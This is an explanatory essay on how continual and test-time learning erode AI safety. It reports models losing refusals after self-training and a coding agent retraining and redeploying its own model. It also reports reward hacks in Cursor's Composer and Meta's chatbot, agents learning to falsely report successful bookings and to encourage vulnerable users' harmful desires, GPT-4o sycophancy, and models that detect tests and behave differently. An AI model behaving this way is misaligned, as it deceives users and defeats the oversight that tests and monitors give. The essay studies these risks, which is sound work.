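A wrong vote does less damage when the wrong answers are scattered. Suppose that, of 64 samples, six agree on a wrong answer, four are right, and the other 54 each give a different wrong answer. The vote still assigns the correct reward to those 54 samples. The update favours the wrong answer that won the vote, but it also discourages the other 54. This helps explain how a model that is usually wrong can still learn something from its own votes.

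*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a label can be wrong. The first is bad luck in sampling. If the model gives the right answer 45% of the time and its most common wrong answer 40% of the time, the wrong answer will still win about three in ten votes of 64 samples, and fewer than one in ten votes of 640. The second is that the model gives a wrong answer more often than the right one, in which case more samples only make the wrong label more certain. This generally can't be detected without outside supervision.

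Wang and colleagues therefore focused on bad luck. Their method makes more cautious updates when the vote is unreliable, and matched or beat the strongest rival in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding an answer only when agreement is strong, and learning from answers that are probably wrong. A two-thirds threshold, for instance, would have stopped the agent from rewarding $34, which had 47% of the votes, but the agent would still reward a mistake that 60 of the 64 samples shared.

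### Maths practice and harmful requests

Training on maths could also change how a model responds to unrelated requests. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid et al., 2026) tested this on five small Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each model trained on competition problems for 250 update steps, with eight prompts per step and 64 votes per prompt, for a total of 128,000 sampled answers. The researchers measured the attack success rate on three sets of harmful requests before and after training.

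Maths alone had little effect in 14 of the 15 comparisons, changing the rate by between −6 and +2 percentage points. In the other, the rate fell by 30 points for the Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Some of this variation probably comes from the tests themselves, since the smallest Llama model's starting rate on the same set of requests was 20% in one experiment and 6% in another.

Khattar and colleagues then mixed in 50 harmless instructions of the kind people give to chatbots. These runs lasted 350 steps so that the models would still get enough maths practice. The table shows attack success rates (%) on one of the three sets.

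| Model | Maths only | Maths and ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 27 → 24 | 27 → 38 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 22 → 21 | 22 → 25 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 9 → 7 | 9 → 22 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 5 → 4 | 4 → 20 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 1 → 1 | 1 → 3 |

All five models became more willing to carry out harmful requests. They also learned less maths than when trained on maths alone, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score fell from 22.0% before any training to 16.9%.

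Khattar and colleagues think that the votes rewarded models for following instructions, which made them more compliant in general. This is plausible, but the software compared answers only by their last token, or word fragment. That makes sense for a maths problem that ends in a number. For a request to write an email, it rewards emails that end the same way, regardless of their quality. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a mixed stream of questions can erode safety than for any particular explanation of why.

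Hostile inputs usually strengthened a model's existing tendency to refuse or comply, and some made models considerably more harmful. As a remedy, Khattar and colleagues tried a simple filter that gave no reward unless the majority answer was a number. It worked in one of the cases they show and failed in two others. They don't report trying it on the ordinary instructions, where it might have helped because few of those call for a number.

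A shop would struggle to avoid this kind of mixture. Its agent might calculate a refund for one customer, write an apology to the next and then hear from a fraudster. A method that is harmless for the calculations could change how the agent treats the fraudster.

### Models that set their own exercises

A model can also train on problems it writes itself. Shao and colleagues, whose memory experiments included the coding agent that stopped refusing, tested four models trained with Absolute-Zero. In this method, the same model writes coding problems and solves them. A program runs the code to check the solutions, and the model earns rewards for correct solutions and for problems of a useful difficulty.

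The table compares these models before and after self-training. The safe rate is the share of 400 harmful requests to which a model gave a safe reply. Only the two coding models were tested on the 160 requests for malicious code.

| Model | Safe rate (%) | Malicious code refused (%) | Maths score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7 billion | 64.0 → 59.5 | | 64.8 → 74.4 |
| Base, 14 billion | 64.8 → 57.0 | | 66.2 → 76.2 |
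| Coder, 7 billion | 70.5 → 63.5 | 31.3 → 0.6 | 54.0 → 72.6 |
| Coder, 14 billion | 66.5 → 60.8 | 32.5 → 5.0 | 54.8 → 78.6 |

The smaller coding model went from refusing 50 requests for malicious code to refusing one. Losses on the general test were smaller. The base models had not had the usual safety training, so they had less caution to lose than a finished assistant, and these results may not predict what would happen to a finished assistant.

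Shao and colleagues also repeated the self-training on the two smaller models for 200 steps and measured safety every 10 steps. Safety declined gradually, with no sudden collapse like the one in their refund experiment. If a model lost 4.5 points evenly over 200 steps, each check would show less than one more unsafe reply in 400 than the check before. A release gate that compared each version only with the previous one could pass all 20 versions, so it has to compare them with the original as well.

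Shao and colleagues looked through the problems and solutions that one model had generated and found nothing harmful. They then trained a fresh copy to imitate the correct solutions, without any rewards. Its safe rate was 52.25%, compared with 63.5% for the version trained with rewards and 70.5% for the original. Safety can therefore decline when a model learns only from code that appears harmless, even without reinforcement learning.

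To repair the damage, they trained the smaller base model on 1,000 examples that contrasted safe and unsafe replies. This raised its safe rate from 59.5% to 62.75%, still short of the original 64.0%. Self-training had left the model with 18 fewer safe replies, and the repair recovered 13. The remaining gap of five is too small to prove that such repairs can't work. But the repair needed outside data and human supervision, which self-training was supposed to make unnecessary.

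### A computer-use agent that lost its caution

Shao and colleagues also tested SEAgent, which operates a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. During training, another program gave it tasks that got harder as it improved. SEAgent became much better at using software. In the image editor GIMP, for example, its success rate rose from 23.1% to 42.3%.

After self-training, the share of 140 risky tasks that the agent completed unsafely rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. The agent had previously refused to add a horrific picture to an ordinary video to frighten people on social media, but now it opened the editor and added the picture. It had also tended to avoid phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, but its unsafe completion rate on these rose from 18.2% to 71.4%. The size of this increase is uncertain because each category had only about 14 tasks and the two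 percentages don't fit the same number of tasks. The rate fell in one category, which involved the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots.

Greater skill doesn't fully explain the increase in completed unsafe tasks. A more competent agent will complete more tasks of every kind, including unsafe ones, but Shao and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge whether the agent intended to do something unsafe, whether or not it succeeded. The rate of unsafe intent rose in most categories too.

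### Drift without exploratory harm

Most of this training took place on closed problems, where an attempt changes nothing outside the exercise. *SIA-W*, a system presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, improves an agent's tools and prompts and then updates the agent's weights on closed tasks such as classifying criminal charges and speeding up code for graphics chips. Adding the weight updates raised the agent's score on the legal task by 16 percentage points, and its mistakes during training affected no real cases.

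Training on a closed problem can cause drift because its lessons can last, but it doesn't by itself cause exploratory harm. For example, the refund agent issues no refunds while it samples 64 answers to the kettle question.

One of those answers may still reach the customer, who then gets $3 too little. This harms the customer, but it isn't exploration, because the agent calculated its rewards from the votes and learns nothing from what happens to the customer. If the shop later trained the agent on the customer's complaint, the same refund would count as exploration.

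Drift can be dangerous without any exploration. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant that keeps learning from its users, some of whom are security researchers with good reasons to discuss software flaws. Over six months, it gets better at exploiting those flaws without anyone intending it, and the results of its original safety tests no longer apply. Drift could also increase exploration risk later. If an agent like SEAgent lost its caution in closed training and then worked on real accounts, it would probably try more things that a careful agent would avoid, though none of these experiments tested that.

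### An agent that retrained its own model

Training is no longer a self-contained problem once the new weights go into service. The security firm Irregular studied this in September 2026 in a controlled experiment, described in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*. One open-weights model powered both a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. The application translated plain English into an invented query language, and at first it got every test query wrong. The researchers told the agent that users were getting incorrect results and asked it to fix the system, without mentioning training.

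The agent concluded that the model was the source of the problem, retrained it, and replaced the version that powered both the application and future copies of the agent. Agents were more likely to propose such an update when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when the application had an obvious fix. Capable models often proposed one unprompted but were less reliable at carrying out the whole update. Irregular also showed that a model could absorb sensitive information during retraining and repeat it later without access to the source, and that retraining could remove a learned refusal. These changes affected every service that used the model.

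The experiment shows how an agent can turn closed training into an action on the world, but not how often this happens in ordinary companies, because the researchers had given the agent access to everything it needed. Adjusting a copy of the weights affects nobody, but replacing a model that other people use has consequences that the agent can't predict well. If it then checks the results and tries again, it is exploring in a way that affects everyone who uses the model.

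Irregular recommends separate controls on whether an agent may change the model and on how the company tests and approves the result. For example, a company could let an agent train a copy in a sandbox but require a person's approval before the copy replaces the deployed model. If a bad version were deployed anyway, engineers could restore the old weights, but they couldn't take back private information it had already given to a user.

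## Training on live user feedback

When a developer trains a model on live user feedback, the rewards come from people using the product. Majority votes and self-written exercises lack this direct connection to what customers want. But instead of practicing, the refund agent now sends its answers to real customers, whose reactions help train the next version.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI. Its agent, Composer, reads files, runs commands and edits code at a programmer's request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described in March 2026 how the company retrains Composer on its users' behaviour:

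1. Cursor serves a checkpoint, which is a saved version of the model, to its users.
2. Software in the editor records how they respond, over billions of tokens of interaction.
3. A data pipeline converts these responses into rewards.
4. The training algorithm adjusts all the model's weights.
5. Cursor runs the new version on its test suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench.
6. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version and starts again.

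A cycle takes about five hours, so users can encounter several versions in a day. As in ordinary training, each version must pass a release gate, but Cursor cannot reset the environment or choose the situations the model faces. Cursor accepts this because a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate accurately than the programmer. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, gave another reason to distrust simulators. Models can sometimes detect that an environment is fake, and they then behave differently than they do in production.

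Live training comes last, after a large amount of simulated training. Cassano explained that people won't use a bad model, so it would get no feedback to learn from. In simulation, a model can also attempt one task 16 or 128 times so that the attempts can be compared, while a live request yields a single attempt. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied some of the infrastructure, said that a failed simulation only wastes computing time, but a failed live attempt reaches a real person.

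Cursor A/B tested the results on Composer 1.5. The agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and response delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample size or margin of error. Cassano declined to say what the reward measures. If the reward closely resembles the first two measures, the A/B test checks the model on quantities it was trained on and would probably miss reward hacking on either one.

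By November 2026, the model menu on Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok but not Composer, so the training loop may have changed since March.

### Why the data must be fresh

Cursor first used this approach on Tab, a smaller model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. The programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained the method in September 2025 with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

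0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore gets the highest expected reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on jumps to other places in the code.

To raise the average reward, J(θ), the training algorithm follows a policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) ∇log π_θ(a | s)].

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is the action the model took, and R is the reward. The term ∇log π_θ(a | s) is the change in the weights that would make that action more likely. The model acts partly at random, as a deliberate form of exploration on live users, and the algorithm makes the actions that earned high rewards more likely and the others less likely.

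The average, E, covers actions that the current model takes. After an update, the recorded actions come from the previous model, so they no longer give the right average. Suppose the refund agent asks 10% of customers for a photograph, and they don't mind. Training on their reactions makes it ask more often. If the shop keeps training on the same records, every update pushes the agent towards asking, even after it has begun asking everyone and customers have started to complain, because the records contain none of those complaints. The Composer team similarly explains its short cycle by saying that old data increases the chance of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

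Fresh data therefore protects against one kind of mistake, but Cursor can get it only by releasing each new version to users. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), who argue in *Position* that deployed agents should keep learning, point out that this requirement comes from the chosen algorithm, not the coding work itself.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both changes are relative, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. They mostly benefited from seeing fewer unwanted suggestions.

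### How many requests a faulty version handles

Cursor's Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next step. If one version served all the traffic during a cycle and had a fault that appeared in 1 of every 100,000 requests, the fault would appear about 250 to 330 times in that cycle at the average request rate.

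| Time in service | Requests handled | Times the fault occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 25 million | 250 |
| 2 hours | 33 million | about 330 |
| 1 day | 400 million | 4,000 |
| 60 days | 24 billion | 240,000 |

Jackson and colleagues don't say that each version serves everyone. If a version served only a tenth of the traffic, the fault would occur about 25 to 33 times before that version was replaced. A pre-release test of 10,000 typical requests would miss the fault about 90% of the time.

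Fast replacement greatly reduces exposure to a fault compared with releasing a new version every two months, but only if the next version doesn't have the same fault. Each version starts from the last one's weights, and training will strengthen the fault if users reward it. If engineers take a day to notice, they will have released 12 to 16 more versions by then.

The harm from 250 faults depends on the product. A bad Tab suggestion changes nothing until the programmer accepts it, whereas 250 mistaken refunds of $300 would cost the shop $75,000. Composer falls in between, because it can run commands but a programmer supervises it. That supervision may become less frequent. Composer's users usually responded within an hour of an edit, but Cursor expects agents to work for hours in the background before anyone looks. Cassano said the training cycle will then have to get longer too, so the agent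 could take many more actions between a mistake and its correction.

### Two reward hacks in Composer

Composer works by calling tools, such as a program that reads a file. At first, Cursor discarded any training example in which a tool call was invalid. Composer then began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example brought no negative reward.

Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure. A task with a 30% chance of success then has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, while a broken call has an effective reward of 0. The training didn't have to reward broken calls directly. Each failure made the valid calls less likely in similar situations, and because the probabilities of all actions add up to 100%, broken calls became more likely. This process could produce broken calls without any plan on the model's part, although Cursor describes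 them as deliberate.

Jackson and colleagues fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. They don't explain how they discovered it.

In the other hack, Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, which looked like good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and there was no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but under this reward the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply without a correction. The team noticed the change through monitoring and modified the reward to stabilize the behaviour.

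Tab's reward also gives a score of zero for doing nothing. This is useful in Tab because a programmer loses little when no suggestion appears, but in Composer the same score let the agent avoid work the user had asked for.

Taking reward away from an agent for asking too often, as this correction did, may also stop it from asking when it should. In the theory of safe exploration, an agent should ask a person before taking a risky action. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether Composer still asked the right questions after the change.

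### Are real users harder to fool?

Cursor acknowledges that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, because every step from data collection to reward calculation can contain a loophole. But it argues that hacks are harder to sustain in production than in a simulator, where a model that cheats gets a higher score, because "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving" and each hack leads to a repair. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

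That condition is hard to meet, and neither of Cursor's examples met it. Composer learned both hacks even though users were present. When it made broken calls, the software discarded the evidence before training. When it asked too many questions, engineers had to notice a falling editing rate and change the reward. These cases support the weaker claim that live use gives an attentive company more ways to discover a hack.

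Developers can also use feedback from real users as a reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot at Meta on Love Reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages received one, so the researchers first trained a separate model on a million past messages to predict the reactions. They then trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on three rewards: helpfulness, safety and the predicted Love Reactions. They fixed the weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) and varied the weight for love. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

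| Version | Weight on love | Love Reactions | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | | | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and past messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The aggressive version sometimes produced a goodbye turn after turn when a user had typed gibberish. Per 100,000 responses, it received about 28 more hearts than the baseline and used "bye" about 2,080 more times.

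An A/B test that counted only hearts would have chosen the aggressive version. Han and colleagues at Meta recognized the hack by reading conversations. Users also tended not to reward refusals, including proper ones, and hearts were negatively correlated with safety. Filtering such examples out of the data helped only slightly, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward. A cheerful tone probably pleases programmers less than people chatting for company, but these results are strong evidence that training on feedback from real users doesn't automatically prevent reward hacking.

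*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), another project on real conversations, reports better results. Training on users' natural replies to the model, drawn from a fixed set of conversations, improved both personalized answers and reasoning. The paper predicts major gains from training in a live loop with users but does not test this.

### Failures that users cannot see

Users can penalize only the failures they notice. Composer might write code that works but lets strangers read a customer database. If the programmer misses the flaw, keeps the code and sends no complaint, the edit counts as a success on both of Cursor's published measures. Flaws that surface months later, and harms to people who never use the editor, are also unlikely to affect a reward that Cursor calculates within hours.

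Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed early on, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, that training on user feedback can teach an agent to deceive or manipulate users. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked the agent to book a trip, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Because users disliked hearing about errors, the agent learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the user might not want to travel after all.

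Another model then screened the training data and removed harmful conversations. This stopped the agent from learning to lie about bookings, but the agent learned to talk users out of the trip instead, which is harder to detect.

Williams and colleagues simulated therapy conversations in which only 2% of users were easy to manipulate. These users gave good ratings when the chatbot supported a harmful desire, such as taking drugs. The chatbot learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful desires, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no different from the original model's.

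This kind of harm doesn't show up in average approval. If 70% of ordinary users approve of the chatbot, and targeting the vulnerable 2% raises their approval from 30% to 90%, overall approval rises from 69.2% to 70.4%, and an A/B test would show an improvement. The users in these experiments were other language models following instructions, so the results don't show how common such behaviour would be among real people.

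*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied hidden failures over much longer periods. Small Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters worked through 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge accepted. In one group of experiments, the judge was a separate model that read the simulated user's reaction but never saw the result.

In a simulated shop, users knew whether the purchase was right, but some were polite about failures. An early judge took remarks like "thank you so much for trying" as praise, and three of five runs collapsed after the first night. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs stayed close for two weeks to a model trained on the true outcomes, then declined. By day 60 those four scored 9 to 22 out of 100, while that model scored 62. Their lessons were still mostly correct, but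 there were only about two a day, and Kongsilp doesn't know why the runs declined.

In customer-service tasks, the users couldn't see the company's database, so they couldn't check whether the agent had done what they asked. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their flights, then thanked it and left even though it had failed to do so. The judge correctly classified this as approval. Across these runs, the agent had failed the task in 80% of the conversations the judge accepted.

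After 30 days, the larger model's success rate on all test tasks had fallen from 23% to 4%. But models that learned only from real successes also got worse, falling from 23% to 13%, so hidden failures explain only part of the decline. The difference was clearest on airline tasks, where models that learned from true outcomes ended at 35% and those that learned from reactions ended at 2%. Each condition had only three runs.

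Cursor's situation is better in several ways. Programmers can run and inspect the code, and one mistaken reaction has little effect among billions of tokens, whereas in Kongsilp's runs a single bad lesson could make up most of a night's training. More data doesn't help, though, when many users make the same mistake. If customers usually thank an agent for a cancellation that never happened, it will learn the wrong lesson more reliably from a million conversations than from ten.

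### OpenAI's withdrawn update

OpenAI made the same kind of mistake, though it updated its model much less often. In about a year to May 2025, it released five major updates to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. After the April 2025 update, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

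The update passed its automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. It gave the favourable test results more weight than the testers' doubts and released the update.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from usage data and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. People had used the update for up to five days.

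User feedback therefore helped cause the problem and then reveal it. A person may well give a thumbs-up to a flattering answer and later object to a chatbot that flatters everyone. OpenAI could restore the old model, but it could not undo any impulsive decisions users had made on the new one's advice. It has since said that it will block a release over behavioural problems even when A/B results look good.

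### Lyft's matching system

The ride-hailing company Lyft has used live learning on a larger physical system since 2021. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe an algorithm that decides every few seconds which driver should collect which passenger. It isn't a language model. It estimates V(s), the amount that a driver at a given place and time can expect to earn over the next few hours. It updates this in real time, as soon as it has matched a driver with a passenger:

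V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γ^d V(s′) − V(s)).

Here r is the fare, s′ the driver's situation at the destination, d the length of the trip, γ the discount factor and α the learning rate. Suppose V is $225 in Oakland at 7 a.m. and $200 in San Francisco on arrival, and the fare is $45. Without discounting, the match is worth $245, which is $20 more than the Oakland estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the Oakland estimate rises to $227.

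Each match also moves a driver. If the algorithm sends many drivers to San Francisco because earnings there are high, they compete for the same passengers and earnings fall, so the algorithm's own decisions make its estimate wrong. Behdin and colleagues regard this as the main reason Lyft's system needs to keep learning. Because each decision changes the conditions, no one can repeat it under the original ones to see what the alternative would have done.

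For the same reason, Lyft couldn't use an ordinary A/B test. If the new algorithm matched half the passengers, it would also improve the distribution of drivers for the other half, which would bias the comparison. Lyft instead ran switchback experiments, in which a whole region alternates between the old algorithm and the new one. Most measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch, so each period had to last more than four hours, and the analysts discarded data from around the switches. The experiment ran for a month across all of Lyft's regions.

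With the new algorithm, requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13%, passenger cancellations fell by 3%, and the share of five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft used internal models to estimate the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year. Comparing periods of a few hours can't measure slower effects, such as drivers leaving the company, because the same drivers work under both algorithms.

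An early version of Lyft's system did not account for some details of the market and recommended poor matches in what Azagirre and colleagues call "a nontrivial number of cases". Sébastien Martin, one of the researchers, told Kellogg Insight (2023) that such a system can also disrupt other teams' work, since a pricing experiment needs everything else to stay constant. *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance*, from Lyft's competitor Uber, describes live learning as challenging because its decisions affect how real people move.

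Lyft limited the danger by letting the algorithm choose only among matches that the company had already judged feasible. The designers also used a simple formula for V because they thought a deep neural network was not transparent enough. When a match is bad, someone usually loses a few minutes or dollars.

### Exploration accidents and reward errors

A failure is a reward error if a perfectly accurate reward would have prevented the harm. It is an exploration accident if the harm came from trying an action whose result nobody could predict. In that case, a better reward helps only after the agent has tried the action.

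| Case | What went wrong | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Random variation produces some unwanted suggestions | Exploration, with trivial harm |
| Composer's broken tool calls | Cursor discarded the evidence of failure | Reward error |
| Composer's unnecessary questions | Avoiding an edit had no penalty | Reward error |
| Meta's goodbyes | Hearts often came at the end of conversations | Reward error |
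| GPT-4o's flattery | User ratings helped weaken a restraint on flattery | Reward error |
| Lyft's early poor matches | The algorithm left out details of the market | Design error |

None of these companies reports an exploration accident that did serious harm. The most harmful case was probably GPT-4o, which had the slowest retraining loop, so reward errors can occur without rapid retraining.

Exploration still plays a part in reward errors. Composer had to make some broken calls before it could learn to make them, and in live training it could do so while working for real users. In a simulator, the same reward error would have harmed no users before release, and testers might have found it first. But live training also let Cursor release a fix within hours.

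This record provides little evidence about more dangerous work, because companies choose which failures to publish and the mistakes in most of these products had minor consequences. For example, a programmer can ignore a bad suggestion, and a passenger can wait for another car.

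## Whether a frozen agent is safer than one that keeps learning

For work where a mistake costs more than a bad suggestion or a late taxi, a company can let its agent learn on the job, or it can freeze the agent and replace it from time to time. The argument for freezing has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A test describes the system that testers examined.
2. A frozen system remains the system they examined.
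3. The test results therefore keep their value for as long as the system is in use.

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that input filters, safety training and sandboxes all rely on the assumption that the system doesn't change between its release and the next security audit.

Freezing an agent keeps what people have learned about it accurate, but doesn't make it behave well. A frozen refund agent that pays 2% of false claims on its first day will keep making the same mistakes. But the shop can measure the loss once, budget for it and have a person handle the cases the agent gets wrong.

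### How test results go out of date

Some tests measure what a model can do. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a government institute testing whether a model could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. The institute's report on a frozen model holds until the developer releases a new version, but a report on a learning model becomes less reliable as the model learns, and nobody knows how fast. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warns that test-time training could give a model a new ability, such as carrying out a cyberattack, or bring back a behaviour that its developer had removed.

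Other tests measure what a model refuses to do, but learning can weaken those refusals. Suppose 95 of every 100 customers who protest against a refusal are honest. A refund agent that learns from customer satisfaction will learn to give in, because that usually works, and a fraudster then only has to protest. The Oxford post describes the same problem in a coding assistant whose users say they are security professionals, usually truthfully. The assistant could also learn to recognize the formal wording and systematic probing of a safety test and be more careful there than with ordinary users, in which case even a new test would be misleading.

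Retesting after every change soon becomes impractical. If 10,000 copies of the refund agent each handle one case a day and learn from it, testing each copy on 1,000 questions means 10 million test answers a day, or 1,000 for every real customer. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider such testing infeasible for systems that adapt often and separately for each user. *R-BED* (2026), a proposal for evaluating whole AI systems, aims to avoid constant retesting by having companies track how long each test conclusion holds and what should happen when it lapses, but nobody has yet shown that this works.

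Learning also undermines the system card, in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and test results. After a million interactions, the model may no longer match its card, and it isn't obvious when the changed model should get a new version number. If it then causes harm, investigators have to work out whether the original training, later learning or both caused it.

A monitor is a program that watches an agent's inputs, answers or written reasoning for signs of trouble. Developers usually tune monitors on the released model. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect two kinds of error once the agent changes. The monitor may raise alarms about requests the agent has since learned to handle, and it may miss failures that didn't exist when the developer tuned the monitor.

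Some developers leave dangerous material out of the training data. A frozen model can still look up such material, but it can take in only a limited amount during a session and forgets it afterward. An agent that keeps learning could accumulate the material over many sessions. A filter on what the agent learns would help, although a hostile user could supply the information in pieces that each look harmless. In *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, Subramani and Arike expect data filtering to become less useful for this reason, though it might still shape a model's tendencies early in training.

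### Small losses that add up

Lin, Deng and colleagues calculate that a 1% loss of safety compliance per generation, meaning one round of self-modification, adds up to a loss of about 40% after 50 generations. If compliance starts at c₀ and each generation keeps 99% of what it inherits, then

c₅₀ = c₀ × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605c₀,

so 60.5% of the original compliance remains. At Cursor's pace of one version every five hours, 50 generations would take just over ten days.

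The calculation assumes that the losses are independent of one another. Each generation loses the same share of what is left, whatever happened before, and the change is always for the worse. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Assumption | Compliance after 50 generations, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| Every generation loses 1% | 60.5% |
| The first ten generations lose 1% each, and later ones lose nothing | 90.4% |
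| Each generation is equally likely to lose or gain 1% | 100% on average, typically within about 7 points |
| Every generation would lose 1%, but a release gate rejects any version more than 5% below the original | 95.1% |

The experiments don't support the assumption that loss happens at a constant rate. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, most of the damage came early, and the refund agent that Shao and colleagues tested became unsafe suddenly. Lin, Deng and colleagues also expect real losses to look manageable until they pass some threshold. The 60.5% figure doesn't predict how any particular agent will change, so it is best read as a warning about what step-by-step checks can miss.

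### Testing the path an agent takes

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that testers study an agent's trajectory, the path its behaviour takes as it learns, instead of a single snapshot. Before release, testers would put many copies of the agent through long simulated histories. They could write some of the customers' messages themselves, have simulated customers react to the agent, or let the agent choose what to do next. At regular intervals, they would pause learning to test each copy. This would show roughly which behaviours the agent can develop and how likely each one is.

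The same records could train a predictive monitor. Each record contains the agent's state at some point, the interactions that followed, and the behaviour that testers measured afterwards. The monitor could learn from many such records to predict whether, for example, another month of angry customers will make a particular refund agent too generous. The shop could then step in before the agent changes.

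Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran repeated tests of this kind in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, though they measured trading skill, not safety. They gave agents with fixed models five opportunities to update their notes, skills or workflows. After each one, they tested a read-only copy on the same unseen trading tasks. They also repeated the tests on an agent that learned nothing, because scores vary by chance.

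In one part of the study, agents first practised one kind of task and then three unrelated kinds. Agents using a method called SkillOpt lost an average of 0.53 points more of their earlier skill than the non-learning agent, but 5.20 points more in the worst tenth of results. The other eight configurations lost less than the non-learning agent. No method reliably revised a rule after the market changed. The study also covered only five updates, which is very few compared with months of use.

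Longer forecasts may face a more basic problem. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that learning agents could be chaotic, like the weather, so that tiny differences grow until prediction fails. If a 0.1% difference between two refund agents doubled with every session, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten sessions, to roughly 100%. Measuring the starting state ten times as precisely would extend the forecast by only three or four sessions.

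An agent could also settle into one of several stable patterns. A refund agent that happens to meet grateful customers early might become lenient, attract people who praise leniency, and become more lenient still. Another copy might become strict through the same kind of feedback. If one history in 1,000 leads to a harmful pattern, a test of 200 simulated histories has an 82% chance of missing it. To prove that no harmful pattern exists, testers would have to rule out every possible history. An attacker can also search for a harmful history that the testers missed.

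Pacchiardi and colleagues think that developers may be able to design around these obstacles. One option is an update rule that shrinks small differences between similar agents over time. Another is to stop an agent from accumulating experience beyond the point where forecasts are reliable, or to pause and roll back learning when a monitor can no longer predict what comes next. Exploration makes this harder because an agent that seeks novelty may escape a bad pattern but also becomes more sensitive to small differences. Whether any of these designs would work for a general-purpose agent is an open empirical question.

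### Four ways the world changes

Behdin and colleagues reject the idea that a frozen agent is the safe default. They argue that an agent should keep learning whenever its environment is too complex to master beforehand and it still receives a trustworthy reward signal. They make an exception for agents that have already solved their task and have nothing left to learn, such as a program that plays perfect checkers.

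Their argument starts from four ways a deployed agent's situation changes. The table applies them to the refund agent and adds what the agent would need in each case.

| Source of change | In the shop | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own actions | Easy refunds attract more doubtful claims | Fresh data, sooner if customers react quickly |
| Outside events | A new kettle has a new kind of fault | An update when the kettle goes on sale |
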